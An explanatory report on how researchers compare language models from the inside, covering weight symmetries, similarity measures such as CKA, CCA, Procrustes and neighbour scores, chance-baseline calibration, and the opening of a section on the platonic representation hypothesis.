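# Comparing language models through their activations and weights

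## What does it take to compare two language models from the inside?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Its developers choose an arrangement of arithmetic operations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts those numbers until the program predicts a large body of text well. People usually compare two models by their answers, for instance by giving both the same exam. Researchers can also compare the numbers inside them, but this is difficult because two models can do the same job with very different internal numbers.

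One reason to compare models from the inside is to learn whether findings from the few models that researchers have studied closely hold for others. Another is to trace ancestry. Developers often make a new model by modifying an old one, and the new model inherits the old one's training data, and perhaps its biases and legal obligations. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, had no documentation, and that fewer than 30% named a parent model. A search of the collection for "peacock" returned fewer than 100 results, although tens of thousands of image models train on a standard dataset that includes peacocks. The problem is growing, as the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to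 theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). If researchers can tell what a model does and where it came from by examining its activations and weights, they could use these to help organise the collection where documentation is missing.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. An unfinished sentence such as "The cat sat on the" is first split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point (or an arrow) in a space with one axis for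 each number. In Pythia-70m, a small model from the research group EleutherAI, each vector has 512 numbers.

The vectors now go through a stack of layers, six of them in Pythia-70m. Each layer has two steps. The attention step mixes information from earlier positions into each vector, so that the vector at "sat" comes to depend on "cat". The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The outputs of the non-linear function are the values of the layer's neurons. Both steps add their result to the vector they started from, which produces a running total from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this total the residual stream.

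After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the logit for "mat" is 2 higher than the logit for "sofa", "mat" is about 7.4 times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

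The entries of all these tables and matrices are the model's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every sentence. The numbers the model computes at its layers for a particular sentence are its activations, which change with the input. We can therefore compare two models' outputs, activations and weights.

Outputs are easy to compare if two models share a vocabulary, because the score for "mat" means the same thing in both. But outputs give only a partial view. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey of similarity measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that similar outputs can come from different activations, and that activations that seem similar can still lead to different outputs.

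### Why the numbers do not line up

The obvious way to compare two models inside would be to set the first number in one against the first number in the other, the second against the second, and so on. A very small network is enough to show why this fails. Let it have one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two neurons' values, each times its outgoing weight. Now swap the two neurons, moving their incoming and outgoing weights along with them:

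| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Neuron values for input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −1 | 2, 5 | 6, 0 | 12 |
| Swapped | −1, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 6 | 12 |

For an input of −2, both versions give 10. Their outputs match for every other input too, because the swap only changes the order in which the network adds two terms. The incoming and outgoing weights have to be swapped together, since swapping only the incoming weights would change the output for an input of 2 from 12 to 30. Although the outputs match, the two weight lists differ in every position. Treated as points in a four-dimensional space, the lists are about 7.1 apart, which is further than either is from a network whose weights are all zero. The activations differ as well. For an input of 2, they are 6 and 0 in one version and 0 and 6 in the other.

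The same holds for any number of neurons, and *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the algebra in one line. Write the network as W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of incoming and outgoing weights, and σ is the non-linear function. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons and Pᵀ the matrix that undoes the reordering. Then

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

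The first step works because σ treats each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after applying σ gives the same result. A change to the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged is called a symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces the reordering symmetry to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with 256 neurons has 256! orderings, a number with 507 digits, and nothing in training favours one ordering over another. The small network's non-linear function also allows a continuous family of symmetries, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes alongside the reorderings. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output the same.

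Rotation is a bigger problem than reordering. The axes of the residual stream can rotate as well as trade places, because no non-linear function acts on its numbers one at a time. Rotating them is like rotating the grid printed over a city map, which gives every building new coordinates without moving any of them. In a transformer, the matrices that take numbers out of the residual stream and put numbers into it can be adjusted to compensate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a language model with about 200 million weights, after simplifying one component whose arithmetic depends slightly on the choice of axes. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that touches the stream. The model's error on test text changed by much less than it varies between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.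 Rotation can also hide a model's ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that a suitably rotated language model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so someone could disguise a copied model's weights and pass it off as new without any loss of quality.

In practice the axes are only partly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues also found that in a typical layer of their model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 axes carried extreme values, which should not happen if no axis is special. They suspect the cause is Adam, the usual rule for updating weights during training, because it scales the update for each stored number separately. They do not claim to have settled this, though *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats the explanation. The finding is little help in comparing models, because even if some axes become special within one training run, that gives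 no reason for axis 17 in one run to match axis 17 in the next.

Evidence from separate training runs suggests that copies of a model do not represent information along the same directions in activation space. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start, using sparse autoencoders, which learn to break activations into simpler components and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on one copy rebuilt another copy's activations less accurately than guessing their average every time. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the autoencoder's score came within 0.025 of its score on the copy it was trained on, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The fitted rotations looked statistically like random ones. These models are very small, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds for models with more than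 10 billion weights.

### Comparing relations, or fitting a map

Both ways round the mismatch begin by showing the two models the same fixed list of inputs, the probe set. For each input, each model produces an activation vector at whichever layer the researcher has chosen. The vectors that one layer assigns to the whole probe set are that layer's representation of it. In the notation of Klabunde and colleagues this is a table with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. (Many authors, Ferrando and colleagues among them, use "representation" and "activation" interchangeably.)

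Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains the idea with a probe set of animal names. Here is a toy version in which each vector has just two numbers:

| Input | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| jellyfish | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

We can measure how alike two of these vectors are by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. For vectors of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them. Comparing each word's vector in one model with its vector in the other gives 0 every time, as if the two models had nothing in common. But the scores between different words are the same within both models: 0.8 for dog and cat, 0 for cat and jellyfish, and −0.6 for dog and jellyfish.

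Researchers can also compare how two models relate inputs to one another, instead of comparing their vectors directly. For each model, they build a similarity matrix, a table of how similar the model's vectors are for every pair of inputs, and then measure how well the two tables agree using one of several competing scores. Reordering or rotating a model's axes doesn't change the distances or angles between its vectors, so it doesn't change the table. The models can also have different widths, because a hundred inputs give a 100-by-100 table whether the vectors have 512 numbers or 5,000. The two models can even take different kinds of input, as long as the inputs pair up. Much of the best-known work in this area shows pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model.

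The alternative is to fit a map that carries one model's vectors onto the other's. In the toy case, a quarter turn anticlockwise matches them exactly, and McCann's fitted rotations are maps of the same kind in 512 dimensions. Fitting a map takes more work than comparing a pair of tables, but a researcher can then use it to carry a tool or a finding from one model to the other. A map can also make two models look more alike than they are. A reversible linear map may stretch and shear as well as rotate, and Klabunde and colleagues relay the objection that such a map can make almost any two representations match exactly when a layer has more neurons than the probe set has inputs. A good fit is then very weak evidence of similarity, and a fair test has to use inputs that were not used in the fitting. Allowing only rotations makes the map much less flexible, but it may miss a real correspondence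 that involves some stretching.

Whichever method a researcher picks, the result describes two models on one probe set. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models at the University of Chicago, told Quanta Magazine that a test on a single dataset does not show how the result generalises.

Researchers can compare two models' weights without a probe set if the models share some other reference, such as a vocabulary. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, describe an experiment by Guy Dar, Mor Geva and colleagues on two separately trained copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. Dar's team expressed each layer's weights in terms of the words in the vocabulary, then looked for the best pairing of layers between the copies. The paired layers seemed to serve similar functions. Without the translation into words, the pairing looked random.

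### Many models in one space

The same method extends to more than two models. We can score the similarity of every pair and put the scores in a table whose rows and columns are models instead of inputs. Each row describes one model by its similarity to all the others. We can compare these rows directly, unlike raw activations, because the fifth entry is always the similarity to model five.

One can also turn the scores into distances and look for an arrangement of points that reproduces them. If models A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart, then placing A at (0, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4) reproduces all three distances. Every model then has a position in a common space, even though no two models share an internal axis. With hundreds of models, a two-dimensional map can only approximate the distances, and some similarity scores do not behave like distances.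 The positions also depend on the probe set, the layers and the score used. Comparing every pair is also difficult at scale, because 2.96 million models make more than 4 trillion pairs.

### Who can look inside

Comparing two models from the inside requires access to their weights and activations. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) also ask for the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain all of its probabilities. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) objects that most releases leave out the training data and training code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses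 that a release is permanent, because nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) were open-weight in 2025.

What outsiders can compare depends on the access that the developer grants. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also read the weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes gradients in white-box access, which measure how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places access to logits or to some of the activations in a grey area between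 the two. Most outside evaluators work with black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

A commercial chatbot is usually a language model plus hidden instructions, filters and perhaps a web search, and Michaelov and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given answer. They conclude that a closed model is not sufficient for research into internal mechanisms, while an open-weight model sometimes is, depending on whether the research also requires the training data or code. Outside researchers therefore compare activations and weights mainly in open-weight models. Only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives white-box access, can check directly whether the results extend to that model.

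## How is the similarity of two sets of activations measured?

A similarity score takes two models' representations of the same probe set and returns one number. Below, X and Y are the two tables of activations, and n is the number of inputs. Most of the scores first subtract each neuron's average, so that the vectors are centered on zero.

The scores differ mainly in which changes to a representation affect them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a good score should stay the same when a representation is rotated, reflected or rescaled as a whole, but should change when one direction is stretched more than another. Networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most, and a score unaffected by stretching does not capture that agreement.

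Three tiny models show how the scores behave. Each maps four inputs to vectors of two numbers:

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

Model B's activation vectors are model A's, rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in length. Model C's are model A's with the vectors for inputs 2 and 3 swapped, so input 1 lies opposite input 2 instead of input 3. We want a similarity score that is unaffected by the rotation and scaling between A and B but reflects the different relationships between inputs in A and C.

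### Fitting one set of vectors to the other

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in each model's space such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower model has no directions left. If the narrower model has p neurons, this gives p correlations, and a common score is their mean:

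mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

For A and B, both correlations are 1. For A and C, subtracting each vector's second number from its first gives 1, −1, −1, 1 for the four inputs in both models, a correlation of 1. Adding the two numbers gives 1, 1, −1, −1 in A and 1, −1, 1, −1 in C, a correlation of 0. The mean of the two correlations is therefore 0.5.

CCA's main weakness is that its score stays the same when any reversible linear map is applied to the activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property gives random vectors the same score as a perfect copy when a layer has at least as many neurons as the probe set has inputs. Even in narrower layers, CCA gives a direction with almost no variation the same weight as the direction with the most.

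Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) tries to discard noise before applying CCA. It keeps only the directions in which each model's vectors vary most, enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variation (often 99%), and then applies CCA to those. However, CCA still weights the kept directions equally, and the result depends on the share chosen.

The Procrustes distance allows a much less flexible map. It asks how close a rotation or reflection Q can bring one set of vectors to the other:

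Procrustes distance = the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all Q

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A standard matrix factorisation gives the best Q directly. Rotation doesn't change the distance, but rescaling can. The distance between A and B is 2, and it falls to 0 when they are rescaled to a common size. We can turn the distance into a similarity by dividing it by ‖Y‖ and subtracting the result from 1. For A and C this gives 0, because even after the best rotation, C is as far from A as four zero vectors would be.

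The main weakness of Procrustes is its rigidity. Two models may group inputs in the same way and still score badly because one of them stretches some directions. Whether the activations are rescaled first also matters. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, included two versions of Procrustes that differ only in this preprocessing, and they were sensitive to substantially different properties of the models.

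### Comparing similarity matrices

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids fitting a map. It starts from the two models' similarity matrices, K and L, in which each entry is the sum of the products of two centred vectors' matching numbers. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Model A's matrix has four 1s on the diagonal, a −1 wherever two inputs are opposite each other (four entries, since each pair appears twice), and 0 everywhere else. Its squared entries sum to 8. Every entry of B's matrix is four times the matching entry in A's, but the factor of four cancels, so the CKA of A and B is 1. C's matrix has its −1s in different places, so it shares only the diagonal 1s with A's. The products of matching entries therefore sum to 4, and the CKA of A and C is 4/8 = 0.5.

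CKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections and overall scaling, but not by uneven stretching. It resembles CCA with each direction weighted by how much of the variation that direction carries. This weighting made a large difference in a test by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for CCA and its variants. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every score they tried did reasonably well.

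The weighting is also CKA's main weakness, because a few extreme values can determine the score. For example, we can add a third number to each vector in A and C, equal to 0 for the four existing inputs, and add a fifth input that both models map to (0, 0, 10). The models' activations for the first four inputs differ exactly as before, but their CKA rises from 0.5 to 0.999.

A variant called RBF CKA replaces the dot products with a function that decreases with distance, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²). A small σ makes the score depend mostly on inputs whose activations are close together.

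Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, also compares relations between inputs. For each model, it lists the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then computes the correlation between the two lists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. This form of RSA ignores rotation, overall size, and any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. For A and C it gives −0.5, since the pairs furthest apart in A are among the closer ones in C.

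RSA's main weakness is that it relies mostly on pairs of largely unrelated inputs. A probe set of 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, and at most 10,000 of them join an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours. So even when two models agree closely on which inputs are nearly synonymous, their RSA score can mostly reflect how they arrange unrelated inputs.

### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score looks only at the close pairs. For each input i, find the k inputs nearest to it in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and count how many appear in both sets:

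mutual k-NN = the average over all inputs of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 2, the neighbours of input 1 are inputs 2 and 4 in model A and inputs 3 and 4 in model C, so the models share one of the two neighbours. The same is true for the other inputs, so the score is 0.5. Adding the extreme fifth input would not change the neighbours of the first four.

The neighbour score depends only on which inputs are in each neighbour set. Suppose half the inputs in a probe set are names of animals, the other half are names of tools, and the activations for each half form a tight cluster. Moving the clusters ten times further apart would change the CKA with another model but not the neighbour score.

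The score's main weakness is that what counts as near depends on k and the size of the probe set. An input's ten nearest neighbours make up a tenth of a probe set of 100 inputs, but in a set of 100,000 they may be near-duplicates of it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that enlarging the probe set while keeping k fixed makes the score compare the models at shorter distances. The same two models can therefore score as similar on a small probe set and as dissimilar on a large one.

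### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. It cuts two trained networks at a chosen layer and connects the first part of one, f, to the second part of the other, g, through a small new layer s. An input x then produces the output g(s(f(x))). Training adjusts only s. The score is how much worse the joined network performs than the original network containing g.

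Stitching does not detect differences that the stitching layer s can undo, which include rotation and stretching if s is linear. It also tends to miss features that the second network never uses. Stitching is related to the matrix-based scores. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched model's error from how well the two similarity matrices agree. The paper also suggests stitching from an untrained network as a control, since s may learn part of the task on its own.

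The weakness of stitching is that the result depends on how researchers train the new layer. They can train it to make the joined network give correct answers, but experiments in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) show that this can feed the second network activations far from any it normally receives. The method then sometimes rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. According to the same paper, it is safer to use direct matching, which trains the new layer to reproduce the second network's own activations.

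Direct matching has a cost too. It penalises every mismatch equally, including mismatches that later layers would ignore, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) therefore calls it potentially too strict. Its proposed compromise trains s so that the joined network imitates the second network's activations at every later layer up to the last but one. Stitching is also expensive, because each comparison needs its own trained layer. One table in *How not to Stitch* took 22,880 of them. (Maps fitted between language models, which have practical uses beyond scoring, come up later.)

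### What unrelated representations score

The CKA of 0.5 between A and C is below the average for random pairings of their inputs, even though it looks like moderate similarity. There are 24 ways to match A's four vectors with C's. In 8 of them, inputs that are opposite in one model are also opposite in the other, and CKA is 1. In the remaining 16, CKA is 0.5, so the average is 2/3.

This average is the chance baseline, and it differs between scores:

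| Score | A and B | A and C | Average over 24 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Procrustes similarity (after rescaling) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| RSA | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mutual k-NN (k = 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |

For linear CKA the average over all pairings has an exact formula. Write tr K for the sum of K's diagonal entries. Then

chance CKA = (tr K · tr L) / ((n − 1) ‖K‖ ‖L‖)

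In the example, this is 4 × 4 / (3 × 8) = 2/3. If both models spread their activations evenly over d directions, the formula simplifies to d/(n − 1).

Gröger and colleagues show why this matters for real models. If two tables contain pure noise, any neuron in one will have some small accidental correlation with any neuron in the other. CKA squares these correlations, so they add up instead of cancelling out. Wider models have more pairs of neurons, so the baseline score grows roughly as width divided by sample size. For Gaussian noise of width d in both models and n inputs, the baseline is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. A study that uses the same probe set for small and large models will therefore find the large ones more alike, even if nothing else differs.

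Width also inflates the score of models that are truly similar. Gröger and colleagues consider two models whose shared signal accounts for half of the variance. The models' CKA would be 0.25 over unlimited inputs, but on a probe set of fixed size, the measured value approaches 1 as the models get wider.

The baseline of the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on width. If two models are unrelated and there are n inputs, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore also k/(n − 1), which is slightly under 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. In the same group's simulations of other baseline scores, RSA stayed near zero at every width, Procrustes drifted upwards with width, and mean CCA peaked where width and sample size were about equal.

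A second problem is that deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two models with 40 layers each have 1,600. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected highest score among M unrelated pairs exceeds the ordinary baseline by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ measures how much individual scores fluctuate. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of chances, but the search still inflates scores more for deeper models.

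### Calibrating a score

The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose works for any of these scores. For one pair of layers it goes as follows.

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in one model meets a random input in the other, and compute the score again. Do this K times.
3. Put all K + 1 scores in order and choose a false-alarm rate α, such as 0.05. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st lowest of 201.
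4. Report the calibrated score, which for a measure with a maximum of 1 is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s falls below τ.

If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is 0.2/0.6, or one third. A score of 1 stays at 1, provided τ is lower. Zero marks the top of the range expected by chance, so the calibrated score is stricter than one that only subtracts the average. The shuffles also give a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, all divided by K + 1. Four inputs are too few for even models A and B to pass this test, since a third of all pairings reach a CKA of 1.

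When a study reports the highest score among many layer pairs, it must select the shuffled scores the same way. Each round applies one shuffle to all layers of the second model, recomputes the score for every layer pair, and records the highest. These maxima replace the shuffled scores in steps 3 and 4.

Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They generated unrelated tables with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 columns, using both ordinary and heavy-tailed noise. Raw scores rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. When they added a shared signal, the procedure detected it more often as the signal grew stronger. In another test with heavy noise, raw scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 after the noise had overwhelmed the signal, while calibrated scores fell to nearly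 zero.

One test of the correction for depth used pairs of unrelated artificial models with between 2 and 128 layers. The highest raw CKA across layer pairs rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove this rise, but calibrating the maximum itself did.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) corrects CKA's bias with a formula instead of shuffling. Gröger and colleagues got nearly the same values by shuffling, which needs no new derivation for each score. Shuffling is also fast, as 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

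Calibrating a score by shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the probe set contains ten paraphrases of each of a hundred sentences, the shuffles have to keep each group of paraphrases together. A positive calibrated score also shows only that the correct pairing gives a higher similarity than random pairings, which is easy to achieve for two models trained on the same text.

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs can hide real similarity. Suppose one layer pair scores 0.5 against a chance level of 0.1, and another scores 0.45 against a chance level of 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, but the threshold comes mostly from the second pair, so calibration removes much of the first pair's real similarity. The chance level of CKA rises with the number of directions that the activations effectively use, and they argue that calibration can therefore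 erase a real trend across models. This matters for the dispute over convergence discussed later. Comparing fixed layers avoids the problem but requires choosing the layers in advance.

### Which activations, on which inputs

All of these scores assume that the activation vectors have already been chosen. A language model produces one vector per token at every layer, so researchers have to reduce each sentence to a single vector before comparing. Some use the final token's vector, which in most current models is the only one computed from the whole text. BERT has a special token for this purpose. Many researchers average the vectors of all tokens.

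Averaging activations across tokens can make unrelated words look almost identical. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared words inside models such as Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini. At first, almost any two words in such a model, including words picked at random, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. This happened because a single token at the start of the text had activations so large that they dominated the average, whatever the text was about. Leaving that token out fixed the problem.

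Text length can also distort the comparison. The average of many token vectors varies less than the average of a few, with the variation shrinking roughly as one over the square root of the number of tokens. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out that long texts can therefore look more alike than short ones regardless of their content. It compares activations at matching token positions instead, but the results still vary greatly between models. CodeLlama's activations for Python programs and for their counterparts in other programming languages had an average CKA of 0.65 in the version with 7 billion weights and 0.997 in the one with 13 billion.

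Researchers can also let the model continue the text and use the activations at the tokens it generates. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses this method to compare language models with vision models. Averaging the activations over the generated tokens gave higher CKA and mutual k-nearest-neighbour scores than using any single token, and the scores kept improving as the models generated more text. Two studies of the same pair of models could therefore reach different conclusions just because they used different tokens.

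Measured similarity also depends on which layer the activations come from and where in the layer they are read. Kornblith and colleagues studied an image network whose layers add their results to a running total, as transformer layers do. They found that activations were similar from layer to layer when read from the total, but not when read in the middle of a layer's computation. Smooth similarity across the layers of a transformer's residual stream, which is its running total, may therefore be partly a result of the design.

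The probe set can change which models look alike. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether the similarities between vision models on one set of images carry over to another. The training objective, meaning the task the models were trained on, affected this consistency more than the other model properties the paper considers. The choice of similarity score also mattered. Linear CKA agreed strongly with RBF CKA at a moderate σ, less well with RBF CKA at a small σ, and only moderately with RSA.

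### How far to trust CKA

CKA is probably the most widely used of these scores, so its failures have received the most attention. One failure is that CKA can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) follows up a result by Davari and colleagues with an image classification experiment. It shifts activations but keeps the classes separable by a flat boundary, so a simple classifier could work as well as before. CKA still falls as the shift grows. Similarly, Shi and colleagues note that a distortion can lower CKA even if it keeps all distances in the same order, and so leaves every point's nearest neighbours the same.

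CKA can also get the order of two comparisons backwards. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, before and after training. One would expect trained models to be more alike than untrained ones, whose weights are random:

| Models | Mutual k-NN | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.05–0.06 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 |
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 |

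Only the neighbour score gave the expected order. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few neurons with extremely large activations in the trained models. The chance baseline may explain much of the rest. The probe set had only 24 pairs of concepts, while each vector has hundreds of numbers, and random activations produce a very high CKA at that ratio. If a single direction dominates both trained models, chance CKA is only about 1/(n − 1) for n inputs, or 0.02 for 48. So both CKA figures could be close to chance, in which case we can learn very little about training from the comparison.

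Even when sound, scores such as CCA and CKA indicate how much two representations overlap but not which features they share, as Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*.

It's hard to say which score is best, because nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are. Klabunde and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of six tests in which the right answer is reasonably clear. In two of the tests, models that differ more in their accuracy or their individual predictions should also differ more in their activations. Three tests use groups of models trained on correct or random labels, with or without a give-away clue in the input, or with varying amounts of altered data. Models from the same group should be more similar than models from different groups. In the last test, layers close together in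 one network should be more similar than layers far apart.

In a test of 24 measures on language models, vision models and networks that process graphs, no measure ranked first for all three. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for vision was Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets. One version of Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

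The overall ranking hides large differences between the tests. For BERT models trained to judge film reviews, CKA ordered the layers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.96) and tracked differences in individual predictions fairly well (0.48), but it was unrelated to differences in accuracy (−0.06). It was also poor at telling apart models that relied on a give-away clue to different degrees, scoring 0.38, where 1 is perfect separation. Three neighbour-based measures scored 0.64 on that test.

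Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models, which seems a reasonable default for comparisons like theirs. They tested BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights, all fine-tuned for classification, and used only the last hidden layer except in the layer test. They ranked the measures separately for each architecture, so the models in each ranking had the same width. CKA's first place is therefore not evidence that it can compare models of different sizes without calibration.

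## What does the platonic representation hypothesis claim, and on what evidence?

The platonic representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent data in more similar ways as they improve, because they all learn from data about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a position paper that combines a survey of earlier work with some new experiments. They write that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data.

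The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. Here the models are the prisoners, and text and images are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

The hypothesis has four parts:

1. Separately trained models represent the same inputs in similar ways.
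2. They become more similar as they get larger and more capable.
3. This also happens between models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images.
4. The models are approaching a statistical model of reality, meaning a representation of how likely the events behind the data are, separately and together.

All four parts concern similarity matrices. Two models have converged if both assign the same similarity to an apple and an orange, and likewise for every other pair of inputs. They could still have different axes and very different weights.

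Evidence for one part of the hypothesis need not support the others. Two language models trained on the same text might grow more alike only because both get better at picking up the quirks of that text. That would fit the first two parts without supporting the claim about reality. Growing similarity between a language model and a vision model is harder to explain this way, so the argument depends heavily on comparisons between these two kinds of model.

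### Earlier findings

Some of the earliest evidence came from stitching, which connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on labelled photographs of objects (ImageNet), with layers from a network trained on scenes (Places). Connecting the two directly produced a network that got more than 99% of its answers wrong. With a trained stitching layer in between, replacing only the first layer left the error at AlexNet's own 43%. Replacing the first five raised it to 65%, or to 50% if the replacements came from another network trained on ImageNet. The early layers were therefore almost interchangeable, while the later ones depended more on the training data.

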